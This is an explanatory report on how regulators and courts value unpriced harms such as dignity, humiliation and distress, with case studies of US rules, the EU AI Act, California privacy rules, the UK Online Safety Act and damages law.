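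President Obama's Executive Order 13563, from 2011, requires agencies to quantify benefits and costs as accurately as possible, but also permits them to consider values that are hard to measure, including "equity, human dignity, fairness, and distributive impacts". According to Sunstein, the reference to human dignity was new. The order doesn't require agencies to consider dignity, and private citizens can't sue to enforce such orders, even if they think an agency has ignored a harm to their dignity.

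Circular A-4 turns the orders into practical instructions, and OMB has changed it twice since 2023. Under the original 2003 version, analysts who think unpriced effects are likely to be important should do a breakeven analysis and, where possible, explain which of those effects matter most. The 2023 version contained a stronger warning that priced net benefits can mislead when important effects have no price. It also suggested asking the people affected how a rule would enhance or diminish their dignity. But it made breakeven analysis optional, something analysts "may" consider.

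In February 2025, OMB reinstated the 2003 version of Circular A-4 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*; *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, 2025), as President Trump had directed in an executive order (Federal Register, 2025). The order treats Executive Order 12866 as still in force and doesn't mention Executive Order 13563. For harms without a price, agencies no longer have official advice to ask people about their dignity, but they once again have a firm instruction to do breakeven analysis.

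Neither version settled how much influence an unpriced benefit should have. In a draft of the 2003 guidance, OMB told agencies not to use such benefits as "trump cards", especially when the measured benefits overwhelmingly favoured another option, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The Center, an advocacy group, accepted in *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* that the final wording was better but doubted that it would matter in practice. The economist Kenkel complained that the 2023 draft departed from standard practice in its treatment of unpriced benefits, while Silverman thinks the final 2023 version was too conventional. OMB endorsed pricing clean air, nature and the risk of death, which are not sold in markets, yet treated dignity and civil rights as unpriceable. Silverman finds no coherent principle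 behind the distinction and would rather have the public deliberate about what such things are worth.

The wider requirement is still controversial. Speck (2026) reports in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that the analysis the White House requires leaves out the main purpose of many tax and benefit rules, which is to change who gets money.

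### The rear-camera rule

In 2014 the Department of Transportation finalised a rule requiring rear-view cameras in all vehicles sold after 2018. It expected the rule to cost $546–620 million and produce priced benefits of $265–396 million. For the rule to break even, the unpriced benefits therefore had to be worth roughly $150 million (the lowest cost minus the highest priced benefit) to $355 million (the highest cost minus the lowest priced benefit). Even that range may be too narrow, because the Department thought that costs could reach $924 million and priced benefits $595 million.

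The Department gave several reasons to go ahead. Many of the victims would be very young children, and in some cases the driver would be the child's own parent, who would suffer lifelong anguish. Disabled and elderly people were also at risk and less able to get out of the way. Cameras would also make driving and parking easier. The usual value of a statistical life, $9 million, is based on risks to oneself, so it leaves out the parents' anguish.

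The Department listed these benefits without asking whether they could plausibly cover the shortfall. Sunstein estimates whether they could, using a shortfall of about $200 million. If easier driving is worth at least $30 per car, six million cars would add $180 million. (His draft says 60,000 cars, but that would add only $1.8 million.) He also cites evidence that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, twice the standard figure, and using that value would add $45 million. The total of $225 million would cover a $200 million shortfall but not one of $355 million.

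The $30 is the weakest part of the calculation. A camera cost about $45 for many cars, and many buyers didn't seem willing to pay for one. Sunstein suggests that people may not appreciate the technology until they have used it. That is plausible, but the $30 is then a prediction about what drivers will come to think, which is less reliable than a minimum based on what they already pay.

### Three aids to breakeven analysis

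The rear-camera calculation is a breakeven analysis of the gap between costs and priced benefits. Critics could say its answer is just a hunch. Sunstein suggests three ways to make the analysis more disciplined.

Breakeven analysis works best when the agency can find a bound, a figure that the benefit is very likely above or below. Suppose a rule costs $1 million and prevents at least 20 rapes in prison. If preventing each rape is worth at least $300,000, the benefits are at least $6 million, so the agency doesn't need the exact value to know that the rule is worthwhile.

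An agency without a bound can compare the harm with others that already have an official value. In that period, the Environmental Protection Agency valued a case of chronic lung disease at $21,000 and cardiovascular problems at $42,000. The value of a statistical life can serve as a ceiling for many harms short of death. As Sunstein points out, it would be hard to defend valuing a sea otter's life as highly as a person's.

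If comparisons don't help, the agency can offer a conditional justification, stating what would have to be true for the rule to be worth its cost. Suppose a rule spends $200 million on cleaner water. Each improvement has to be worth at least $10 million if the rule improves 20 small ponds, but only $1,000 if it improves 200,000 lakes and rivers. An agency that doesn't know how many bodies of water the rule will improve can't yet justify it, but it knows what to find out, and outsiders can check its assumptions later.

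### An invented safeguard against fake sexual images

Regulators can apply the same method to AI. In an invented example, a safeguard for image generators would cost $20 million a year and prevent 10,000 non-consensual sexual images. Dividing the cost by the number of images gives a breakeven value of $2,000 an image.

The regulator could get a lower bound by adding up what victims spend. If they spent an average of $600 per image on therapy, lawyers and getting the pictures taken down, the humiliation, fear and damage to reputation would have to be valued at only another $1,400 to justify the safeguard. The $2,000 total is nearly five times the official $430 for an emergency asthma visit but less than a tenth of the figure for chronic lung disease. Somebody who thinks being the subject of a fake nude is worse than five emergency asthma visits should support the safeguard. But these comparisons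 cover only health, so they are less helpful for a woman who is degraded without becoming ill.

The justification also depends on the safeguard preventing 10,000 images. If half the users went to another app, it would prevent only 5,000, and the breakeven value would rise to $4,000. The regulator would also have to consider how many harmless pictures the safeguard blocks. Sunstein notes that costs can be hard to price too, such as the loss of privacy when airport scanners show images of people's bodies.

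It also matters whether the regulator counts images or people. If each of the 10,000 images shows a different woman, the regulator has to decide whether sparing her the image is worth $2,000. If the images show only 500 women, the safeguard costs $40,000 per woman. The total is the same, but by counting people the regulator can ask a more realistic question about what happens to somebody who appears in 20 such images.

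### Wheelchair access and prison rape

The Justice Department faced this problem in 2010, when it revised the accessibility standards for buildings. Some of the costliest changes required more space beside toilets. The space lets wheelchair users move onto a toilet from the side, which is the safest method and often means they don't need help. Sunstein reports that the Department could not price the stigma and humiliation they would avoid, so it calculated how much avoiding them would have to be worth per visit to justify the cost.

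| | Doors that open outwards | Doors that open inwards |
|---|---|---|
| Costs minus priced benefits over the life of the rule | $454 million | $266.3 million |
| The same gap per year, annualised over 54 years | $32.6 million | $19.14 million |
| Uses per year by people with the relevant disabilities | 677 million | 8.7 million |
| Breakeven value per use | Just under 5 cents | About $2.20 |

Rooms with inward-opening doors are more expensive to alter, because the door takes up space, and far fewer disabled people would use them. The Department judged that safety, independence and freedom from humiliation were likely to be worth the cost in both cases. Dignity was an important reason it kept requirements whose priced benefits were lower than their costs.

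Both figures look trivial, and Sunstein warns that dividing a cost into such small pieces can mislead. Somebody who uses a toilet at work twice a day, 300 days a year, makes 600 visits, which comes to $30 a year at 5 cents a visit and $1,320 at $2.20. If wheelchair users would pay $200 a year for independent access, as in Sunstein's earlier hypothetical, the benefit would easily exceed the cost of the first requirement but fall well short of the cost of the second. The Department had no evidence of what they would actually pay.

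The Department also tried spreading the cost over the whole population. Depending on the requirement, the average American would have to value better access at 2 to 7 cents a year. Sunstein objects that this measures the wrong people's preferences. He thinks the Department should have asked what access is worth to the people who would use it, and perhaps to their friends and families, whom agencies don't usually count.

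For its 2012 rule on prison rape, the Justice Department had estimates of what preventing a rape was worth but didn't know how many rapes the rule would prevent. The estimate from a survey of what the public would pay to prevent a rape was about $310,000. Compensation in the legal system suggested about $480,000 for an adult and $670,000 for a juvenile. The rule would cost $468.5 million a year, according to Masur and Posner. The Department concluded that the rule would break even if it prevented 1,671 rapes a year, which implies a value of about $280,000 each. Preventing that many would reduce the annual total, which Sunstein takes to be 260,000, by less than 1%.

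Sunstein thinks the analysis was reasonable, but he wanted the Department to explain why the rule would prevent at least 1,671 rapes. He also criticises the survey because it asked about rape in general, and because it asked people to value a benefit to others without considering what else society might spend the money on. Asking prisoners what they would pay would also be a poor measure, since they can't afford much, so he concludes that legal compensation was probably the best one available. The Department took that measure from the courts, which also have trouble pricing grave injuries to dignity and mental health.

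### Should agencies publish a guess?

Masur and Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, think agencies should put a figure on every benefit, even if it is a guess, so they see no use for breakeven analysis. They also find it puzzling that OMB's instructions don't tell agencies what to do with the result. If a regulator decides that preventing a fake nude is worth more than $2,000, it must have at least a rough idea of the value. Masur and Posner think it should publish that estimate and revise it as evidence arrives.

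Masur and Posner apply this to a 2011 rule that entitled more disabled workers to adjustments such as voice-recognition software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission estimated the cost at $60–183 million a year but left most of the benefits unpriced, including less stigma and more self-respect. Masur and Posner say the Commission could have guessed that an affected worker would pay $1,000 for these benefits, though it could not have defended a guess of $100,000. If employers had then produced surveys showing that the real figure was $50, the Commission would have had to reconsider.

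Regulators who don't estimate a benefit may be implicitly guessing that it is worth zero. In a study of 136 regulations, the economist Robert Hahn assigned no benefit to dozens of rules because agencies hadn't priced their benefits, including one that protected farm workers from toxic pesticides. Hahn argued that any other figure would be arbitrary and that zeros would encourage agencies to collect better data. Masur and Posner reply that zero is even more arbitrary. Nobody knows how often people will use drones to spy on strangers in their homes, or how much harm each invasion of privacy would do, but the total harm is certainly greater than zero.

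Their proposal works best when later evidence can correct the guess. After a year, a regulator could find out how many fake nudes its safeguard had prevented, but it couldn't tell from the count whether preventing each one was worth $500 or $5,000. Surveys asking what people would pay to prevent one might help, but only if willingness to pay is the right measure. The legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky argues against pricing dignity at all.

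Masur and Posner also worry that agencies cite dignity to avoid calculating costs and benefits. They collected all 106 major rules issued from 2010 to 2013 and found nine in which an agency claimed that some benefit or cost could not be quantified even in principle. Six of these involved values such as equity and dignity, but all six also had ordinary economic benefits that the agency could have priced. The Labor Department, for example, cited equity in a rule to help veterans, although the main benefits it described were practical, such as connecting veterans with employers.

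In another of the nine, the Treasury mentioned the "intangible emotional costs" of direct deposit for people who were afraid of it. Masur and Posner suggest asking those people how much they would want to be paid to accept direct deposit. That would be a reasonable way to price a dislike of electronic banking, but a less convincing way to price the harm of a sexual assault.

Masur and Posner would let an agency issue a rule for the sake of dignity even when the benefits it can price are less than the costs. They think the agency should price what it can, publish the result, and then say openly that it is going ahead because of dignity. This would make it easier to see when dignity had changed a decision. It would also expose the agency to criticism, and Masur and Posner suspect that fear of embarrassment or a lawsuit is one reason agencies rarely do it.

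### Do unpriced benefits lose?

The best-known rule to suffer because some of its benefits weren't priced was one on mercury from power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 2011 that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. It priced only one benefit of reducing mercury, which was protecting the intelligence of children whose mothers ate contaminated freshwater fish during pregnancy. It expected the rule to save about 510 IQ points in total, worth about $5 million. It described but didn't price mercury's effects on memory, behaviour, the heart, the immune system and wildlife.

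In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it was not even rational to impose billions of dollars in costs "in return for a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". The mercury rule would also have reduced other pollution, with benefits of between $37 billion and $90 billion, but the EPA had conceded that these didn't count when it decided whether regulating mercury was appropriate.

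Masur and Posner believe the rule failed because the EPA left some benefits unpriced. They give an illustrative calculation of one benefit the agency might have added. If mercury gave each of 16.7 million exposed adults a 1 in 50,000 risk of a fatal heart attack, and the rule cut that risk by 2%, it would prevent about seven deaths, worth about $49 million. That is ten times the priced benefit for children. But costs would still be nearly 180 times benefits, so this figure alone would hardly have saved the rule.

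In *Michigan v. EPA*, the Court held only that the EPA could not treat costs as irrelevant when it decided whether to regulate. Sinden (2016) stresses in *Windmills and Holy Grails* that the justices explicitly declined to require a formal analysis, which gives every advantage and disadvantage a monetary value. In an informal analysis, an agency weighs advantages and disadvantages described in words. Courts have usually preferred the informal kind, and Congress has often avoided the comparison by telling agencies to set the strictest standard that is feasible. The case shows that a tiny priced benefit can make a rule look absurd, but benefits without a price can still carry legal weight.

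Masur and Posner's 106 rules provide broader evidence.

| What the agency put a figure on | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| All benefits and all costs | 2 |
| Some benefits and some costs | 48 |
| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
| Neither benefits nor costs | 11 |

Agencies gave no figure for benefits in 47 rules and no figure for costs in 20. Masur and Posner cite similar results from a count by Sinden and from an earlier study by Hahn and Patrick Dudley, which found that estimates of benefits lagged well behind estimates of costs. Dignity explains little of this gap, since agencies blamed missing data or similar problems in 77 of the 106 rules. After the BP oil spill, for example, the Interior Department put no figure on the benefit of preventing another one, although many of the costs of an oil spill can be measured in money.

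All these rules went ahead, so a missing price doesn't necessarily stop a rule. But the 36 rules with priced costs and no priced benefits cost about $150 million each on average, excluding four that saved money, while the 48 rules with some priced costs and benefits averaged about $750 million. Agencies may find it easier to defend an unpriced benefit when the rule costs less.

A stricter test is whether a rule passes when its known costs exceed its known benefits. Only four of the 106 rules did, and in three of those cases the agency was legally required to act. One of the three required more flying experience for airline co-pilots, at a cost of $312.7 million for $23 million in priced safety benefits. The Department of Transportation considered the unpriced benefits small and said that Congress had left it no choice. Such rules show that a statute can require an agency to act despite a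 shortfall in priced benefits, but they don't show that unpriced benefits made up for it.

The rear-camera rule came too late for the sample, and it is an imperfect counterexample because a 2008 law already required the Department to improve rear visibility. The toilet requirements are better evidence that dignity can justify a rule whose priced benefits fall short of its costs, although they were part of a much larger set of accessibility standards. These cases can't show how often regulators decide against a rule despite its unpriced benefits, because the sample contains only rules that agencies issued and leaves out those that officials dropped or never proposed because they couldn't show enough priced benefits.

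Since 2025, the executive order that brought back the 2003 circular has also required agencies to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one and to keep the total cost of new rules within a limit set by OMB, unless the law requires otherwise or OMB grants an exception. Benefits, priced or unpriced, do not offset these costs. In 2016, Sinden called cost-only budgets "patently absurd", comparing them to a business that decides on investments by looking at expenses and ignoring revenue. The hypothetical safeguard would use up $20 million of its agency's limit whether preventing each image was worth $200 or $200,000.

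## What do cost-benefit studies of AI and online-safety rules leave out?

The European Union, California and Britain have each published an official study of what rules for AI or online platforms would cost and what harm they would prevent. In all three studies, analysts estimated companies' compliance costs in detail but could price little of the discrimination, humiliation and distress that the rules address.

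The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) covers its proposal for the AI Act. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) covers draft rules for California's privacy regulator. The rules would require many businesses to conduct cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments, and would let people opt out of some automated decisions, such as hiring decisions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The Online Safety Act* (2024) assesses a British law that requires social media platforms and search engines to protect users from illegal content and children from some legal content.

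| | EU AI Act | California's draft rules | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | €100–500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for checks | $3.5 billion in the first year, and $1.08 billion a year on average over ten years | £2.97 billion over ten years, including £170 million for the justice system |
| Priced benefits | None for safety or rights | $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036, all from less cybercrime | None in the final balance, but seven harms have a price for the breakeven analysis |
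| Counted, not priced | Breaches of rights, which authorities would count once the law applied | 39 million consumers affected | 62% of adult internet users had a potentially harmful experience in a year |
| Only described | Better protection of rights, more trust in AI | Less discrimination, more control over personal data, less reputational and psychological harm | Less of the harms outside the seven, better media literacy |
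| Role of unpriced benefits | The main reason for binding rules | Extra support for a case built on cybercrime | A reason to think the true breakeven point is lower |

### How the Commission compared its options

The Commission considered a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, separate rules for particular problems, binding rules for high-risk systems, the same rules plus voluntary codes of conduct for other systems, and binding rules for all AI.

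The European Commission estimated the cost of its AI rules by multiplying the time each requirement would take by an average hourly wage. For one AI system, the rules on data would cost €2,763, those on documentation €4,390 and those on providing information €3,627, a total of nearly €10,800. The Commission assumed that companies would do about a third of this work anyway. That left €6,000–7,000, which it put at 4–5% of the €170,000 an average system costs to develop. Finally, it applied that percentage to a forecast of AI investment, assuming that 5–15% of systems would be high-risk.

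The Commission made no such calculation for the benefits. A draft table, which the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) attached to its review of the study, lists "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable", meaning impossible to calculate. It lists business benefits such as greater trust as "not directly quantifiable", meaning that officials could in theory calculate them with much more data. The Commission therefore seems to have considered rights impossible to price, even with more data. But the same row covers safety, so the Commission also left out deaths and injuries, which have an agreed unit and which regulators have priced for decades.

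It scored the options from "0" (no better than having no new law) to "+++" (much better). On safety and respect for rights, it judged the voluntary label no better than having no new law, binding rules for high-risk systems better, and rules for all AI much better. Such scores can rank options without putting a money value on them, but they don't show how many people a stricter option would protect.

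The most important choice still depended on the unpriced benefits. The Commission reasoned that a voluntary label had no net cost for companies, because they would join only if the benefits to them outweighed the costs. On the priced figures alone, the label would have been a better option than binding rules. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems, with codes of conduct for the rest, mainly because a label would leave people exposed to systems whose makers didn't sign up.

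The Commission also accepted that a right could override a profit. In its example, recruitment software might be profitable only if the seller didn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission wrote that non-discrimination would then prevail over the lost business. A harm to dignity can therefore change the decision by itself, although nobody has priced it.

Rights had less influence on which AI systems the law should cover. The Commission rejected rules for all AI because they would cost around €3 billion, plus €1–3 billion for checks, "with no or only small additional benefits". It also worried that the burden would discourage useful low-risk tools, including some that detect bias. Its judgement about the benefits is plausible, since software that schedules factory maintenance is unlikely to degrade anyone. But the Commission put no figure on the extra benefits, so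 nobody could check whether they were small.

### California priced only cybercrime

Behnke and colleagues priced the losses from seven kinds of cybercrime: email scams against businesses, corporate data breaches, identity theft, the hijacking of phone numbers, ransomware, networks of infected computers, and other malicious software. They expected audits and risk assessments to reduce these losses, and estimated the savings in three steps:

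1. They projected the losses that Californians had reported to the FBI between 2016 and 2023 into the future. Reported losses would reach $2.4 billion in 2027 and $105.2 billion in 2036.
2. They multiplied these figures by five, because the FBI had found that only about 20% of one ransomware group's victims reported the crime.
3. They assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the losses. In an IBM survey, data breaches cost that much more than average at organisations with poor legal compliance.

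For 2027, this gives $2.4 billion × 5 × 0.126, or about $1.5 billion. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024), the savings average almost $19 billion a year over ten years, far more than the rules would cost.

None of that money comes from the rules on automated decisions. Behnke and colleagues found no data for pricing the benefits of those rules, so they described the benefits in words. Employers would check whether their hiring tools discriminate, people could find out how a company had used a program to make a decision about them, and those who escaped discrimination might have better mental and physical health.

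Even for the crimes that the study prices, the savings include only financial losses. The study describes the fear, anxiety and sense of violation that victims of data breaches feel, as well as the damage to their reputations, but leaves these out of the savings. If an identity thief takes $2,000 from a woman and she then spends a year afraid to open her post, the calculation includes only the $2,000.

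Better data could fill some of these gaps. Researchers could test a hiring tool on matched applications, count the qualified women it wrongly rejected and estimate their lost wages. That would put a price on part of the harm from discrimination, but not on the insult of being rejected for being a woman.

Because the economists assessed the rules as a package, the savings from reduced cybercrime helped justify the automated-decision rules too. On their own, those rules would have shown costs and no priced benefits. The unpriced benefits also didn't help officials decide how strict the package should be. Behnke and colleagues compared it with a version that cost 31% less and another that cost 83% more, and wrote that the unpriced benefits applied to these alternatives as well. They didn't estimate how much more discrimination the stricter version would prevent, so an official reading the study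 couldn't tell whether that version was worth the extra money.

### How Britain priced online abuse

British officials used breakeven analysis to assess the Online Safety Act, asking how much harm it would have to prevent to be worth its cost. They didn't try to predict how much harm it would prevent, because they had few comparable laws to learn from and much would depend on how the regulator, Ofcom, applied the Act and how platforms responded.

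This still required a price for the existing harm. The Department priced seven categories: sexual abuse of children involving physical contact, modern slavery, hate crime, illegal drug sales, cyberstalking, fraud and cyberbullying. For the first six, it tried to include only cases with an online element. Its calculation for hate crime had four steps:

1. Police recorded 75,128 racially or religiously aggravated offences in the year to March 2023, of which 3,795 involved injury.
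2. In earlier police data, about 2.3% of such offences had an online element. Applying that share gave 87 online offences with injury and 1,641 without.
3. The Department valued each offence with injury at £14,800 and each one without at £6,270, which comes to about £12 million a year.
4. It assumed that online harm would grow by 3% a year, added up ten years of costs and discounted the later ones. The total was £101.7 million.

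The Department acknowledged that its count of online hate crimes was probably too low. The count left out hatred based on disability, sexual orientation or transgender identity. Many victims never go to the police, so the abuse they receive adds nothing to the total, and officers may forget to flag a crime as online. Using another figure from the same police data, about 6%, would more than double the number of offences. The Department based its prices on offences of violence against the person because it had no cost data for other kinds of hate crime.

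The Department did price some distress when it came with a recorded crime. Its figure for modern slavery, £329,720 per victim, includes emotional as well as physical harm. It also acknowledged that putting a price on child sexual abuse "may seem reductive" to survivors, and said it did so only to put the costs to business in context.

The seven harms add up to £254 billion over ten years, according to *The Online Safety Act 2023* (2024), a review by the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises British impact assessments. The Act's £2.97 billion cost is about 1.2% of this total, close to the Department's best estimate that the Act would break even if it reduced the harms by 1.3%. A 3% reduction would produce benefits worth 2.3 times the costs.

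Hate crime barely affects this result, since preventing every online hate crime in the estimate would cover only about 3% of the Act's cost. Cyberstalking has a much larger effect. RPC reports that the total rose from £135 billion in the previous version mainly because estimates of how common cyberstalking is had increased. The breakeven point fell from 2.1% to 1.3%, even though the Act had become more expensive. Much of the harm of stalking is fear, so a largely psychological harm can dominate a cost-benefit study once it has a price.

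Such large revisions also make the prices hard to trust. The UK government's *The Online Safety Bill*, an earlier version of the study, had put the breakeven point at 3.1%. Dutton (2021), in *Flawed Economics Behind Online Harms Regulation*, ridiculed an article that used the government's early figures, because its author listed the difficulties of quantifying online harms and then quantified them anyway. Errors in the total matter less under the breakeven method, since the Act would need to prevent only 2.6% of the harm even if the true total were half as large. RPC raised the more serious doubt that the Department had little evidence the Act would achieve even the small reduction it needed.

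### The intimate images that count only as a cost

Intimate image abuse isn't one of the seven harms priced in the British study, a gap that affects cases like Jess Asato's. The Online Safety Act created new offences, including sharing intimate images without consent, and the Department included the expected court and police costs in the Act's total cost. The expected cost of prosecuting a man who shares a fake nude therefore adds to that total, but preventing the abuse adds nothing to the priced benefits unless the case also counts as another crime, such as stalking.

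The earlier version priced the intimidation of public figures, which might have included some abuse of MPs. That category was gone by 2024, and RPC notes that the government had removed it from the proposals, along with misinformation and disinformation.

Other harms have been counted but not given a monetary value. The Department cites a study in which 26% of children who went to hospital after harming themselves had viewed content about self-harm or suicide online. The study shows that many vulnerable children see such content, but not how many would have avoided harming themselves without it. The Department says it couldn't establish that online activity caused some harms, and didn't know how common others were.

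The study also leaves some of the Act's costs unpriced, including its effects on privacy and freedom of expression. Platforms that fear large fines may delete lawful posts. If a filter mistakes a woman's account of her own abuse for abusive content and removes it, the harm to her has no price either. Pricing all the benefits but none of these costs would make the Act look better than it is.

### Industry says the costs were too low

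Businesses and their allies make the opposite complaint about these studies. In Europe, the argument began with a consultants' study that the Commission had ordered to support its own. The consultants put the cost of complying with the AI Act at 17% of investment in AI, compared with the Commission's 4–5%, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.

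The Commission's figures explain most of the difference. Besides the €10,800 for data, documentation and information, it listed €10,733 for making a system robust and accurate and €7,764 for human oversight. All five add up to €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000. The Commission left out robustness because companies need working products anyway, and oversight because that cost falls on the system's users. Leaving out robustness is reasonable for a company that already tests its products well, but oversight is still a cost of the law even though users pay for it.

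CEPS (2021), one of the consultancies, reports that a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, used the consultants' figures to estimate the cost to the whole economy, which led to headlines about $36 billion. The Center's analyst Benjamin Mueller told Tech Monitor that there was less need for a law if companies already did the work. The Commission replied that people's rights and safety "cannot be left to the good will of companies and other actors". It was answering criticism of its cost estimate by citing benefits it had said were impossible to calculate.

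In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, questioned another assumption, that only about 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk. He thought the Act's definition was too broad for that. If half of all systems qualified, the Commission's upper estimate of about €3 billion for all AI would imply around €1.5 billion for high-risk systems.

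California's chamber of commerce (CalChamber) commissioned its own analysis from Capitol Matrix Consulting (2024). According to CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), the consultants found that the official study had underestimated what businesses pay auditors and staff. CalChamber (2025) also says the estimated benefits rest on "an arithmetical error and speculative assumptions".

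The study's formula for the growth of cybercrime looks wrong. It divides total growth by the number of years and treats the result as an annual rate. If losses rose from $100 million to $800 million in seven years, which is growth of 700%, the formula would give 100% a year. But losses that doubled every year for seven years would reach $12.8 billion. The official projection implies that reported losses will grow by about 52% a year until 2036, so it must use compound growth.

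Without any growth after 2027, the savings would still be $1.5 billion a year, more than the average annual cost, although the 2027 figure already includes some of the exaggerated growth. If victims had reported all their losses, the savings would be a fifth as large but would still average about $3.8 billion a year, also more than the cost. With both changes, the savings would be only about $300 million a year, well below the average cost, and the case for the whole package would depend on the benefits that have no price.

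Official reviewers also pay closer attention to costs. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the Commission's first draft partly because it was unclear about costs, and still wanted better evidence for them when it approved the second. Neither opinion objected that the drafts didn't estimate the value of rights. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee commented on the benefits, but its formal rating depends only on the estimate of costs to business and the assessment of effects on small firms. An official who wants a study to pass therefore has more reason to improve the cost estimates than to research harms such as humiliation.

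### Did the missing prices change the outcome?

All three governments regulated anyway. The EU passed the AI Act without putting a price on its benefits for safety or rights. In California, new duties on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits began to apply in January 2026, according to FPF (2025), a privacy think tank. A law that voters approved in 2020 required the regulator to write rules on 21 topics, so the regulator couldn't drop a topic just because it couldn't price the benefits.

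The British Parliament couldn't have relied on the Department's final assessment. The Online Safety Bill became law on 26 October 2023, as 5RB's *Net Benefit* notes, and the assessment is dated almost exactly a year later. Ministers had the earlier versions, but those had higher breakeven points and so made a weaker case for the law.

Missing prices are more likely to have affected how strict the rules were, and here the evidence is mixed. The Commission's rejection of rules for all AI is the most likely case of underweighting, because the Commission compared a large priced cost with benefits it hadn't measured. The British government, by contrast, chose a broader scheme over a narrower one that would have cost about 20% less, even though RPC complained that officials hadn't shown why the broader one was worth the difference. In California, a business group that wants weaker rules on automated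 decisions can point to the money weaker rules would save, while the regulator has no figure for the discrimination they would allow.

Prices put on harms can also influence arguments long after a law has passed. PoliticsHome's *A stronger Online Safety Act will give us growth*, an opinion piece, says that reducing exposure to online harm by 15% would be worth at least £4 billion a year. This is consistent with the Department's study, where a 1.3% reduction is worth £345 million. But the article treats the £4 billion as money that could pay for ending a limit on child benefits. The Treasury can't spend part of that sum, because it is the value officials placed on the suffering of abused children and enslaved people.

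## What do courts pay for injured dignity, reputation and mental health?

A court that finds a company liable for humiliating someone usually has to set an amount, while officials can regulate a harm without pricing it. Other institutions use the courts' figures. The US Justice Department, for example, based one of its values for preventing a prison rape on legal compensation. AI risk assessors could do the same if the awards are sound.

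### Five kinds of award

Suppose the job applicant sues the company whose chatbot invented a fraud conviction. An American court could consider several kinds of damages.

| Kind | What it pays for | In the applicant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Losses with a market price | Wages from the lost job |
| Non-economic | Pain, humiliation, distress and loss of standing | Shame, and friends who stopped calling |
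| Presumed | Damage to reputation that the court assumes without proof | A sum for being called a criminal |
| Statutory | An amount or range that legislators have fixed | Usually nothing, since few laws fix a sum for defamation |
| Punitive | Punishment for especially bad conduct | An extra sum if the company knew the claim was false |

EU law calls non-economic loss "non-material damage". Punitive damages depend mainly on how badly the defendant behaved, and legislatures set statutory sums, so neither directly measures what the applicant suffered.

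### How a court reaches a figure

To win a defamation case, the applicant has to show that the statement was false, that somebody else read it and that the company was at fault. Jurors can work out the lost wages from payslips. For the rest of the damages, they consider how serious the accusation was, how many people saw it and what reputation the applicant had before, then choose an amount that seems fair, without a formula.

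Victims seldom know who believed a lie, so courts sometimes let jurors presume the damage. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building firm was bankrupt. The jury awarded $50,000 in presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court upheld the award, although the firm hadn't proved actual malice, because the report was a private matter. When a statement concerns a public issue, plaintiffs must prove actual malice to get presumed damages. A chatbot's answer to one employer about an unknown applicant looks more like a private matter.

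English judges rely more on comparisons. In 1995 the Court of Appeal cut Elton John's award for a false newspaper story about his diet from £350,000 to £75,000, and said that juries in libel cases could hear what courts award for physical injuries. Privacy awards can be larger. In *Gulati v MGN* (2015), the High Court awarded eight victims of phone hacking between £72,500 and £260,250 each. The judge compensated them for losing control of their private information as well as for distress, which comes close to compensating injured dignity directly.

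English courts set damages for psychiatric injury using guidelines from the Judicial College, which trains judges. The 2024 ranges run from £1,880–£7,150 for less severe cases to £66,920–£141,240 for severe ones. Judges choose a figure based on how well the person copes with work and relationships, whether treatment is likely to help and how long the illness will last. They award lost earnings separately.

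Employment tribunals use another scale for injured feelings in discrimination cases, and claimants don't need a diagnosis to receive an award. For claims brought in the year from April 2025, the ordinary range ran from £1,200 for a minor or isolated incident to £60,700 for the most serious cases, such as a long campaign of harassment.

### When humiliation isn't enough

Courts list injuries to dignity, reputation and mental health as harms and award money for them. It is less certain whether one of these harms alone can win a case, and in American federal law it often cannot.

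In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), a pilot sued for humiliation and distress, but not for financial loss, after one government agency unlawfully told another that he had HIV. The Supreme Court ruled that "actual damages" under the Privacy Act covered only financial harm, so he could recover nothing. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), a deaf and nearly blind woman sued a physiotherapy provider that had refused her a sign-language interpreter. The Court held that victims can't recover damages for emotional distress under the federal laws she relied on, which ban discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Such discrimination may injure only the victim's dignity, which leaves little to claim damages for.

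*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) added a requirement for suing in federal court that matters more for AI. TransUnion, a credit agency, had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, after comparing only first and last names. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in all. The Supreme Court ruled that only 1,853 of them could sue over the false label, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, the Court found, because the label had stayed in TransUnion's files. By the same reasoning, a person who discovers that a chatbot would falsely call her a fraudster may be unable to sue in federal court until it has given that answer to someone else, though state courts can set their own rules.

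Courts often compensate psychological harm only if it meets a medical threshold. English negligence law generally covers a recognised psychiatric illness but not ordinary grief, fear or distress. Many American states restrict claims for distress caused by carelessness to people who were in physical danger or developed physical symptoms, with some exceptions. If the defendant acted deliberately or recklessly, the victim doesn't need a physical injury, but the conduct has to be outrageous and the distress severe.

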